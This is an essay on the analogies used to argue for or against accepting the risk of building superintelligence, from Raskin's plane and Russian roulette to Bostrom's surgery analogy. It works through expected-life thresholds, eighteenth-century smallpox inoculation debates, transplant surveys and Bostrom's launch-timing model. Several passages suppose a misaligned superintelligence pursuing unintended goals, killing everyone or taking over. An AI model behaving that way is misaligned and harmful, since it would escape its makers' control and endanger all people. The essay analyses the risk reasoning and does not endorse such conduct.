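# Surgery, voyages and feared technologies: analogies for accepting the risk of advanced AI

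## What is being compared with what?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would roughly equal human ability, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it in nearly every intellectual task. Some of the people working on these systems think superintelligence might kill everyone, and some expect it to cure most diseases and greatly lengthen human life. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so there is no track record, and much of the public argument relies on analogy. A speaker picks a risk that listeners already know how to judge, claims that AI resembles it, and applies the same judgement to AI.

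People who urge caution have compared advanced AI to a plane that may crash, to a danger worth insuring against, and to a game of Russian roulette. Their opponents reply with analogies that lead to the opposite conclusion: surgery for a fatal illness, voyages of exploration, and technologies that people feared and then adopted.

### The plane, the premium and the revolver

In March 2023 Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris, asked the NBC presenter Lester Holt to imagine that he was about to board a plane and half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. "Leave me at the gate!" Holt answered, according to a transcript posted as *Video Link*. Raskin took his numbers from a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. In the survey's 2023 edition, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording,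 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The same claim opens the summary of Harris and Raskin's talk, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and by May the plane analogy had appeared in a newspaper article, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023).

Later writers have used the plane analogy for other purposes. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) conveys the risk that expert forecasters see in AI by asking readers to imagine flying when five Dreamliners crash every day. He also reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to meet aviation safety standards. That is a milder demand than Raskin's, since a passenger can insist on a safer plane and still want to fly. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026), the passengers are already in the air and have to take the controls from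 the companies. This version is arguably closer to the facts, because no individual can decline to live in a world with superintelligence the way Holt could decline his flight.

The insurance analogy can assume much lower odds of disaster. A homeowner pays a modest premium every year although her house will probably never burn down, because a fire would ruin her. By the same reasoning, society should give up something to avoid an AI catastrophe even if one is unlikely. Similarly, Mekelberg argues in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines* that a person may leave the umbrella at home when there is a 10% chance of rain, but a 10% chance of extinction calls for at least stopping to assess the danger.

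Insurance, taken literally, is a poor analogy because a policy compensates survivors, and human extinction would leave nobody to claim. Insurers also struggle with far smaller AI losses because, as Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* explains, neither buyers nor sellers know how to price such new and poorly understood threats. The premium in the analogy therefore has to pay for prevention, so Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* starts with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car and make death less likely.

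*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how large the insurance premium against AI doom should be. It models a benevolent planner who can give up a share of the world's consumption every year to eliminate the risk. Even at the low odds associated with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a prominent doubter of AI doom, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption annually. That is a large premium, and the calculation assumes that it eliminates the risk entirely, which no existing safety programme is certain to do. The premium could also take the form of a delay to superintelligence. How much society would lose by delaying depends on what happens to people while they wait, which the insurance analogy doesn't address.

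Russian roulette is the harshest of the comparisons. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the policy lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote that even a safer sort of AI amounts to playing the game with humanity, "but with a live round in almost every chamber". They put the odds that high because they believe nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the image largely to object to who is imposing the risk and on whom. At a media roundtable in April 2024, reported in ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, he objected to private companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". He repeated the charge in New Delhi in February 2026, this time against the governments that allow it, according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race'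 risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

### How much work the prize is doing

Some arithmetic helps to show what these analogies assume. Suppose a traveller expects to live another 40 years and, for now, that she cares only about her own expected years of life. If an act kills her at once with probability p, it is worth the risk only if success brings her a gain worth more than 40 × p / (1 − p) years. For Raskin's plane, where p is 10%, the gain must exceed about 4.4 years. No ordinary trip is worth that much, so she would not board. For a revolver with one round in six chambers, p is about 17% and the gain must exceed 8 years. With five rounds, it must exceed 200 years.

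So Holt's quick answer depends as much on the small prize as on the size of the risk. Häggström (2025) is unusually open about this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. In his example, a taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. By the formula above, a passenger with 40 years ahead of her should want nearly five months of extra life in return for that risk. Häggström concedes that a new AI model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but adds that the possible loss also grows, from four lives to eight billion, and that the driver at least asks his passengers.

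Harris and Raskin go further and argue, according to the summary of their talk, that if a dystopia is bad enough, it doesn't matter how good a utopia people hoped to create. That is false for the lone traveller, because she would board the plane for a prize worth five years of life. Anyone defending the claim has to either count losses beyond her own years of life or reject this way of adding up risks.

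### The three replies

The surgery reply differs in that the person who refuses the risk will die anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal condition, which stands for ageing, disease and the other ordinary causes of death. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a chance of dying in surgery that it would be mad for a healthy person to accept.

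The exploration reply appeals to voyages whose crews knew they might not come back. On this view, nobody would have crossed an ocean or landed on the moon if everyone had waited for a guarantee of safe passage. Current writing about AI more often evokes the spirit of exploration than makes this argument. Clear Thinker's *America Is Scared of AI. China Isn't* is typical. It places humanity "at a frontier", recalls leaders who told Americans to go to the moon, and offers a choice between faith and fear.

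The third reply is that people have often predicted disaster from new machines, but societies adopted the machines anyway and life, on the whole, improved. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is by two writers who spent years disputing environmentalist warnings of catastrophe and found that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. But the Swedish columnist Andrev Walden, in *Varför bordar ni ett flygplan med 10 procents risk att störta?* ("Why are you boarding a plane with a 10 per cent risk of crashing?"), calls the comparison with steam engines and industrial robots sloppy and absurd. He argues that there have always been bodies stronger than ours, but humans have never before built something cleverer than themselves.

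### Sceptics and accelerationists

The replies serve two kinds of opponent, who disagree with the cautious about different numbers. Sceptics think the catastrophe probability is small. This is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, often called p(doom). Accelerationists may grant that this probability is large and still want to go ahead, because they dispute the acceptance threshold, the highest chance of disaster at which taking the risk still has the better expected result. Pollsters can ask about the two numbers separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

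A sceptic would agree with Holt about staying at the gate if the engineers had good grounds for their 10%, but he thinks that they have none. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that LeCun, for instance, considers the fear of an AI takeover overblown and centralised control of AI the bigger danger. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz leans towards a group of experts and practised forecasters who put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at 0.38%, though her main conclusion from the spread of forecasts is that "we are clueless". The history of feared technologies is the natural analogy for sceptics, because it bears on whether alarms of this sort tend to come true. Surgery would be an odd choice for them, since a nearly harmless procedure doesn't need a fatal illness to justify it.

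The accelerationist's argument depends on our present condition being like an illness that AI could cure, or at least on AI offering a very large benefit. The engineers' worries do not move him, since he has already allowed for the risk. Past false alarms add little to his case, because they only suggest that the risk is lower than he was willing to grant. Bostrom supplies the argument this position requires, although he is not a straightforward accelerationist. He favours a possible pause late in development and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

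In practice, writers mix the two arguments. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes the sceptic's point by calling the takeover scenario a science-fiction trope, then argues that AI could protect humanity from pandemics and asteroid strikes, a benefit that would matter even if the danger were real. Using both arguments is fine as long as writers don't switch to the second to hide the failure of the first.

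Some of the people building AI belong to neither camp. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, a conversation with Gilman, Russell described company heads who think the danger is real but keep racing because they cannot stop alone. Two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have said that they would stop if everyone else did. Because they defend themselves by saying they have no choice, a patient who elects to have an operation is a poor model for their position.

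Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe often measure different things. The survey behind Raskin's plane asked about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, whereas his plane kills everyone aboard. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, finds a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. That figure allows for the possibility that no sufficiently powerful AI arrives in time. Suppose someone thought superintelligence had an even chance of appearing within the decade, and that nothing weaker could kill everyone. To reach Hinton's 10%, they would have to believe that superintelligence, if it appeared, had a 20% chance of killing everyone within that decade. The odds in Russian roulette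 are known, but Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* describes these AI estimates as subjective levels of confidence, since there are no past cases from which to work out a frequency.

### The parts of the comparison

The analogies all have much the same parts: a risk of acting, a risk of not acting, something to gain and possibly a chance to wait. The parts of each analogy are as follows, where "acting" stands for launching superintelligence.

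| Comparison | Risk of acting | Risk of not acting | Prize | Chance to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | A crash | Almost none | A trip | A later, safer flight |
| Insurance | Ruin without cover | Only the cost of the premium | The premium saved | None once the loss has happened |
| Russian roulette | The bullet | None | None, or money for someone else | Put the gun down |
| Surgery | Death on the table | Death from the disease | Years of healthier life | A better surgeon, while the disease advances |
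| Exploration | Shipwreck | A discovery missed | New lands, trade, knowledge | Better ships |
| Feared technology | The harm the critics predicted | Life without its benefits | Those benefits | Tests and rules first |

The plane and the operation differ in the column on not acting. Baseline risk is the danger a person faces without taking the risky step. At the airport it is close to zero, since a person who goes home from the gate is safe. Bostrom argues that humanity has no such safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day and other threats to civilisation remain. Hunt and Yampolskiy, by contrast, see "no hurry". Each side can fully accept the other's reasoning about planes or heart patients and still reject the conclusion about AI.

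The comparison also depends on whose risk counts, which the table does not show. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well. Bostrom's paper adopts the first view and leaves the second for later work. Hunt and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who asks that decisions about such risks take into account humanity's entire likely future, perhaps billions of years. The choice of view affects how bad both delay and disaster would be. If only present people matter, a 40-year delay would deprive many of them of their only chance to benefit from advanced AI. If everyone who might ever live matters, that delay is a small part of what is at stake, and extinction would be a vastly greater loss than the deaths of the people now alive.

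## When should a patient accept a serious chance of dying?

Whether a patient with a fatal illness should accept a dangerous operation depends on how long she can expect to live without it, how long she can expect to live if it succeeds, and how likely it is to kill her.

### The acceptance threshold

Call her untreated life expectancy L0, her life expectancy after a successful operation L1, and the chance of dying in surgery p. Assume for now that she wants the longest life she can expect on average, that every year counts the same, and that a failed operation kills her at once. If she refuses, she can expect L0 years. If she accepts, she can expect (1 − p) × L1. Accepting gives the longer expected life when

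(1 − p) × L1 > L0, or p < 1 − L0/L1.

The right-hand side is her acceptance threshold. This is the traveller's formula, rearranged to give the highest risk worth taking for a known gain.

Suppose a patient has 2 years left without the operation and 10 if it succeeds. The operation increases her expected years of life if the risk of death is below a threshold of 1 − 2/10, or 80%. At a 50% risk she can expect 5 years, more than twice what she has now. A healthy person with 40 years left might also gain 8 years from an operation, but his threshold is only 1 − 40/48, or about 17%, because he would be risking 40 years instead of 2.

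The patient's threshold rises if illness makes her remaining years worse. If she values a year of illness at half a year of health, her 2 untreated years count as 1 healthy year and the threshold becomes 90%.

Risk aversion lowers the threshold for the risk of death a patient should accept. A risk-averse person values each further gain less than the one before, and a patient with little time may well care more about the next two years than about the eight after them. One simple way to model this is to value a life of L years at the square root of L. Ten years are then worth about 2.2 times as much as two, instead of five times, and the threshold falls to 1 − √(2/10), about 55%. With the fourth root it falls to about 33%. Both curves are only illustrations, and patients differ. But a patient who turns down an operation with a 60% risk of death, even though it would double her expected life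 from 2 years to 4, has not necessarily miscalculated.

### Bernoulli and d'Alembert on smallpox

Two mathematicians argued over a threshold of this kind in Paris in 1760. Smallpox then killed about one person in thirteen. Doctors could inoculate a healthy child by putting material from a smallpox sore into the skin. This usually caused a mild illness and then lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed the child. In a passage reprinted in *The prevention and eradication of smallpox*, Voltaire wrote that other Europeans thought the English mad for giving their children a certain disease "merely to prevent an uncertain evil".

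Daniel Bernoulli set out to measure that evil. His memoir is available in English, with a modern commentary, as Bernoulli and Blower's *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (2004). He began with 1,300 newborns and a table by the astronomer Edmond Halley showing how many people survived to each age. The table did not record who had died of smallpox, so Bernoulli made two assumptions. Each year, one in eight of those who had never had the disease would catch it, and one in eight of those who caught it would die. If ξ people are alive at age x, the number who have never had smallpox is then

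s = 8ξ / (7e^(x/8) + 1).

At age one, for instance, 1,000 of the children are alive and 896 of them have not yet caught smallpox. Bernoulli then worked out the smallpox deaths in each year, removed them, and recalculated how many children would survive. He found that without smallpox, life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months.

He then subtracted the deaths from inoculation. At a risk of 1 in 200, which he took as the very worst case, they reduced the average life by less than two months, to 29 years 7 months. He also calculated that inoculating newborns would do neither good nor harm at a risk of 100 in 943, or 10.6%. The threshold formula, 1 − L0/L1, gives the same answer with his two life expectancies. Bernoulli explained that this break-even risk is lower than one in eight, the share of smallpox patients who die, because smallpox victims, unlike babies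 killed by inoculation, have usually lived for a while first.

Jean d'Alembert replied at the same academy that November. According to Gosztonyi (2021), in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation*, he objected that the chances of catching smallpox and of dying from it must vary with age, and that nobody had the data to say how. He also doubted that average length of life was the right thing to maximise. D'Alembert's *On the Duration of Life* (1768) makes this second objection with a lottery. Half the players die at once and the rest live 100 years, so they live 50 years on average, more than most people can ordinarily hope for. He asked who would buy a ticket, and thought the answer would be the same if the winners lived 1,000 years.

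Bernoulli had considered almost the same gamble and reached the opposite conclusion. He supposed that 1,000 children had 20,000 years of life to share, and asked whether it would be better for all of them to die at twenty or for half to die in the cradle and half to live to forty. He chose the second, because a people who all died at twenty would soon be extinct. But he was asking what would be best for the state, which gains from the survivors whoever they are, while D'Alembert was asking what one person should do, given that this person may be among those who die.

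Risk aversion partly explains why someone would refuse d'Alembert's lottery. Someone who values a life at the square root of its length would refuse to swap 50 years of certain life for an even chance of 100. But she would accept an even chance of 1,000, so d'Alembert's player, who refuses even that, must be more cautious than she is or dislike something else about the lottery. D'Alembert thought the player dislikes the timing, because the lottery concentrates in a moment the risk of dying that ordinary life spreads over decades.

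D'Alembert made the same point about inoculation in an earlier note. Suppose a man expects to live another *a* years, and inoculation would add *c* years but has a 1 in *n* chance of killing him. The usual calculation compares an expected loss of *a*/*n* years with a gain of *c* years. In d'Alembert's example, the man has 30 years ahead of him and the risk is 1 in 300. The loss is then about five weeks and the gain perhaps three years. But he runs the risk this month, and the extra years come at the end of his life, when he may be too infirm to enjoy them. D'Alembert concluded that the immediate risk should count for more and the late years for less, but he knew of no rule for how much.

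D'Alembert's objection can be quantified, though how much less to value later years is a matter of taste. Under the plain formula, a man who would live 33 years instead of 30 should accept a risk of up to 9%. If he values each year 5% less than the year before, the threshold falls below 4%. If he also counts the three extra years at half value because he will be old, it falls to about 2%. D'Alembert was right that the plain formula can overstate the risk a reasonable person would accept, here by a factor of more than four, but even 2% is four times the risk in Bernoulli's worst case.

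D'Alembert also misdescribed the benefit, because three years is an average. Most people would gain nothing from inoculation, since smallpox would not have killed them, and a few would gain decades, starting soon. On Bernoulli's assumptions, a person who had never had smallpox had a 1 in 64 chance of dying from it each year, so waiting about four months was as dangerous as an inoculation that killed 1 in 200. This reply depends on the steady yearly risk that d'Alembert disputed, and Bernoulli allowed that babies might be less exposed in their first year.

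Gosztonyi notes that d'Alembert favoured inoculation, as Bernoulli did, and denied only that calculation could settle the matter. D'Alembert described a father who has his son inoculated and loses him within weeks. Good odds don't comfort this father, because he helped to cause the death. *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) reports that d'Alembert also proposed compensation or a memorial medal for families who lost someone to inoculation. Few of his contemporaries gave up Bernoulli's model because of his objection, but Condorcet and Laplace both saw merit in the objection, according to *Faith Believes, Hope Expects* (2024).

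### What people accept when asked

Without a rule to go by, health economists ask people directly, using a method called the standard gamble. An interviewer describes an illness and asks the respondent to choose between living with it for certain and taking an imaginary treatment that either restores full health or kills her at once. The interviewer raises the chance of death until she no longer prefers the treatment. If that happens at 15%, economists score life with the illness at 0.85, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The 15% is her acceptance threshold, and it already reflects her risk aversion, her impatience and how much the illness bothers her.

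In *Bone Marrow Transplantation for Sickle Cell Disease*, Kodish, Lantos and colleagues (1991) asked 67 parents of children with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, what risk of their child dying they would accept for a cure. A bone marrow transplant could cure the disease but, by the researchers' estimate, killed 15% of patients. The researchers first described a transplant that every child survived, then raised the death rate in steps of five percentage points and recorded the highest rate each parent would accept.

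| Highest risk of death the parent would accept | Parents (of 67) |
|---|---|
| None | 31 (46%) |
| Some risk | 36 (54%) |
| 15% or more | 25 (37%) |
| 50% or more | 8 (12%) |

The "some risk" row includes the last two rows. Thirteen per cent of parents would have accepted both a 15% risk of death and a 15% risk of graft-versus-host disease, in which the transplanted cells attack the patient's body.

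These parents were all considering the same disease, but the risk of death they would accept ranged from none to more than 50%. The 31 who refused any risk probably still thought life without sickle cell disease was better than life with it, although their answers, taken literally, imply that the two are equally good. Some may have been willing to accept a risk of 1% or 2%, which steps of five percentage points would miss. Others, like d'Alembert's father, may have refused to risk killing a child who was alive and might do well.

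The parents' answers were also unrelated to how ill their children were. The formula predicts that parents of the sickest children would accept the most risk, because those children had the least to lose. The study asked only 67 parents, the question was hypothetical, and severity in childhood may be a poor guide to how long someone will live. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that people's choices follow the formula.

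A later survey of 89 parents and adolescents, *Current Attitudes of Parents and Patients towards Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation*, used similar questions and found that 72% would accept a risk of death above 5%. They seem more willing to accept risk than the parents in the 1991 survey, although differences between the two samples could explain this.

### The lion and the crocodiles

Christiaan Barnard, the South African surgeon who performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967, explained why his patient agreed by comparing him to a man chased by a lion to the bank of a river full of crocodiles. The man will jump in, believing that he can swim across. PBS's *Christiaan Barnard* quotes the surgeon as adding, "But you would never accept such odds if there were no lion."

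The exact wording is uncertain. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Christiaan Barnard* has "would not accept", which it takes from a 2005 nursing textbook. Markel (2013), in *How to save a dying heart*, traces the passage to Barnard's memoir *One Life*, but leaves out the sentence about what you would do if there were no lion. That sentence is important because the lion is the baseline risk, and without it the crocodiles are a good reason to stay on the bank. In the formula, a close lion means that L0 is nearly zero, so the threshold is nearly 100%.

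Barnard's patient, Louis Washkansky, was close to death. He was a diabetic in his fifties with incurable heart disease, and his legs were so swollen that doctors had drained them through needles, leaving wounds that became infected, according to *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation*. Even poor odds could have justified the operation, but Barnard told him it had an 80% chance of success, a figure that critics have called "unfounded", according to the encyclopedia entry *Christiaan Barnard*. It's hard to see what the figure was based on, because nobody had transplanted a heart between humans before. Barnard had practised on dogs, but *Christiaan Barnard—The surgeon who dared* reports that he made little attempt to keep them alive. Washkansky lived for 18 days after the operation.

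### Six conditions for a prudent choice

The threshold formula is only as reliable as its inputs, and it leaves out some of the patient's options. A patient is well justified in accepting a serious chance of dying when six conditions hold.

1. She has a reliable bad prognosis. If doctors give her 2 years but she would really live for 5, her threshold is 50% instead of 80%, and an operation with a 60% risk is a mistake. Prognosis is a real difficulty in sickle cell disease. In HCPLive's *Hematopoietic stem cell transplant in SCD*, the physician Biree Andemariam contrasted it with leukaemia in a baby, because nobody can easily tell how long a particular child with sickle cell disease will live. Her colleague Elliot Vichinsky disagreed and stressed that the disease gets steadily worse.

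2. The treatment is known to work. Surviving the operation is of little use if the disease returns or the cure brings new illness. If success means 4 years instead of 10, the threshold again drops from 80% to 50%. Marrow transplants did cure sickle cell disease, but they left some survivors sterile or with chronic graft-versus-host disease, as Sickle Cell 101's *Transplant versus Current Standard of Care for Sickle Cell Disease* explains.

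3. The odds come from a record. Inoculation had one decades before Bernoulli wrote. James Jurin collected results from inoculators across England in 1722–24 and found that 2.1% of their patients died, against 12.8% of people who caught smallpox naturally, according to Nakayama (2023). Jurin's comparison was rough, since some people never caught smallpox at all, but he had counted real patients. Washkansky had only his surgeon's confidence to go on.

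4. There is no safer option. Refusing surgery may mean taking a drug, in which case the patient should replace L0 with her life expectancy on the drug. If the drug would give her 6 years, the threshold for surgery falls from 80% to 40%. The choice that was prudent in 1760 became a poor one after 1798, when Edward Jenner published a way of preventing smallpox with the much milder cowpox.

5. She would gain little by waiting. The formula compares an operation now with no operation ever, so a risk below the threshold can still be too high if the odds are improving. Suppose the patient with a possible 10 years faces a 40% risk today, but the risk will be 20% in a year. Operating now gives her 6 expected years. If she is sure to survive the year, waiting gives her that year plus an 80% chance of 9 more, or 8.2 in all. She should wait unless she has more than about a one in four chance of dying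 in the meantime. Surgery does improve, sometimes quickly. Five years after Kodish and colleagues assumed that 15% of transplanted children would die, Walters, Patience and colleagues (1996), in *Bone marrow transplantation for sickle cell disease*, reported on 22 children, of whom 2 had died. Heart transplants improved more slowly. Surgeons performed 107 of them in 1968, mostly without success, and the field then paused until a better drug against rejection arrived, according to Liebson. By the time Science News looked back at Barnard's era, more than half of recipients were living at least ten years. Washkansky could not have waited for any of this, but a patient with a few good years left might have.

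6. She consents. Patients with the same illness can reasonably have very different thresholds, so a doctor who knows all the odds still doesn't know whether a particular patient should accept them. She also needs honest odds, which Washkansky probably didn't get. Children cannot consent, and parents have to choose for them. Bernoulli thought that his figures settled the matter for princes and fathers alike. A prince could be content with a gain in the average, but a father had to decide about one child, and the 67 parents whom Kodish and colleagues interviewed did not agree on what to do.

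## How does the surgery argument for superintelligence work?

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison can expect to live several more months without surgery. Her chance of dying on any particular day is small, but it rises slowly, and the risk accumulates from day to day. Bostrom thinks the same is true of everyone alive, over decades instead of months.

Bostrom is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," he writes. He counts the 170,000 deaths a day in favour of superintelligence because he expects it to speed up medicine enough to cure diseases and return old people to youthful health. He adds that it might help prevent wars and engineered pandemics, but his basic calculations start from ordinary life expectancy and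 don't count those threats separately.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the argument, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never launches it. The probability of catastrophe replaces the risk of dying in surgery, and the patient's formula, 1 − L0/L1, gives the highest acceptable probability. Bostrom sets L0, the average person's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, at 40 years, and L1, their life expectancy if the launch goes well, at 1,400. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even if superintelligence had a 90% chance of killing everyone, launching it would give the average person an expected 140 years of life, compared with 40 if it were never launched.

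He gets the 40 years by subtracting the median person's age, a little over 30, from worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He bases the 1,400 years on the death rate of young adults. In rich countries, between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. When the chance of dying is the same every year, the average wait for death is one divided by that chance, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance at about 0.07% permanently, the average wait would be one divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

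Bostrom calls this figure conservative because superintelligence could also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. It is conservative as an estimate of how long people would live without ageing, but Bostrom also assumes that a successful launch would end ageing for everyone, and the threshold depends heavily on that assumption. He calculates that if success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

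A better life after the launch raises the threshold in the same way that illness raised the patient's. If a year of life is worth q0 now and q1 after the launch, the threshold becomes 1 − (q0 × L0)/(q1 × L1).

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The exact length of a very long life has little effect on the highest acceptable risk. If the death rate of young adults were 0.05% or 0.08%, that threshold would be 98% or 96.8%, respectively, for life of the present quality. But if ageing turns out to be incurable, the case for accepting a high risk has to rest on how much better life would become.

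These thresholds apply to the chance that AI kills everyone. A superintelligence could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, without killing everyone. Bostrom therefore thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%. This would be right only if enough people survived a misaligned AI and received very long lives from it.

### How long to wait

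Just as a patient may do better to wait for safer surgery, humanity could postpone launching superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's timing model weighs the drop in the probability of catastrophe against the deaths that occur during the delay.

The model uses two hazard rates, which are the chance per year of dying, given survival so far. The rate is m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch and m1 = 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year, after a successful launch. The model also uses a rate of safety progress, the fraction by which the probability of catastrophe falls for each year of waiting. At 10% a year, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The equivalent continuous rate is k = −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105, so a risk that starts at p0 falls to p0 × e^(−kt) after t years.

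If the launch happens after t years, the number of years that a person alive today can expect is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−kt))/m1.

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best launch date depends on what a little more waiting gains and loses. Suppose someone choosing when to launch faces a 50% risk now, safety progress cuts that risk by 10% a year, and a successful launch would give her 1,400 years of life. Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of about 5.3 percentage points a year, which adds 74 years to her expected life. Including the year she lives while waiting, the gain is 75 years. But she also has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and so losing an even chance of 1,400 years, an expected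 loss of 17.5 years. She should therefore wait. If the risk were already down to 10%, another year would gain her about 16 years and lose her about 32, so she should launch.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss. If p is the risk that remains, this happens when

kp/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1, or p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

The launch threshold is the highest risk at which launching immediately is better than waiting a little longer. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), or 18.6%. If the initial risk is below the threshold, the best time to launch is now. If it is higher, the best wait is ln(p0/p)/k years, where p0 is the initial risk, p is the threshold and k is 0.105. That is about 8 months for an initial risk of 20% and 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50%.

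In the model, about a fifth of the people alive today would die during those 9.4 years. The survivors would face a risk of 18.6% instead of 50%. Counting both dangers, a person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50% to 64%, and her expected years rise from 700 to about 910. Even a 20-year delay, more than twice the best one, still gives about 813 years, and any delay of up to nearly 28 years beats an immediate launch.

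With no safety progress, k is zero and the launch threshold is 1 − m1/m0, which gives the same 97% as the now-or-never calculation. So a 97% risk is acceptable only if waiting wouldn't reduce it. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the threshold falls to 18.6%, even on Bostrom's assumptions about the length of life.

The table below gives the launch threshold for each of his rates of safety progress, together with the best wait for three initial risks.

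| Safety progress a year | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

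Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, waiting a year reduces the risk only a little, and people might as well accept the risk while they are still alive. When it is fast, they should wait until the risk is much lower, but that doesn't take long. A long wait makes sense at intermediate rates of progress, when the risk is high and falls just quickly enough to justify the delay.

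An error in Bostrom's table obscures this pattern. The table gives 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1%, but a reader who rebuilt the model in code pointed out in a comment on the online version that the figure should be about 31.4. The formula confirms this, since ln(0.95/0.693)/0.01005 is 31.4. The figure of 14.3 is correct for the neighbouring column, where the initial risk is 80%.

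A larger problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate, which partly explains its short waits. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, regardless of age. That produces the right life expectancy, but it is much too high for the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. The rate would climb as today's population aged, as it does for the heart patient, but a decision about waiting another year depends on the rate in that year. If 0.8% replaces 2.5% before the launch, the launch threshold for 10% safety progress falls from 18.6% to about 6%. An initial risk of 20% would then justify waiting several years instead of 8 months, and a risk of 50% would justify waiting well over a decade.

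The best launch date also differs from person to person, as Bostrom acknowledges. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of only about four months for someone with ten years left (a hazard rate of 1/10), but nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. The old and the sick would therefore want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

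The timing model values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Bostrom relaxes this assumption with a 3% discount rate, under which each year is worth about 3% less than the one before. An expected 40 years of ordinary life is then worth about 18 undiscounted years, and an expected 1,400 years is worth only about 33. Success therefore less than doubles the value of a life, instead of multiplying it by 35. If waiting brings no safety, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%, so a person facing a 50% risk should never launch.

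He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to reach it. But with a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, the launch threshold can never exceed about 34%, however good that life is. Above that level, waiting a year does more to improve a person's chance of reaching that life than to reduce it.

Finally, he adds risk aversion by raising the discounted value of a whole life to the power 0.74, an exponent taken from research in health economics. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin flip that either doubled the value of her remaining life or killed her, but she would accept the gamble if the chance of death were below 40%. Someone who valued a life at the square root of its length would be more cautious and would accept it only if the chance were below 29%.

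The waits for 10% safety progress change as follows. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

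In all four versions, a person who starts with a 50% risk launches once it has fallen to between 15% and 25%. If the risk starts at 10%, as on Raskin's plane, she launches immediately in all four.

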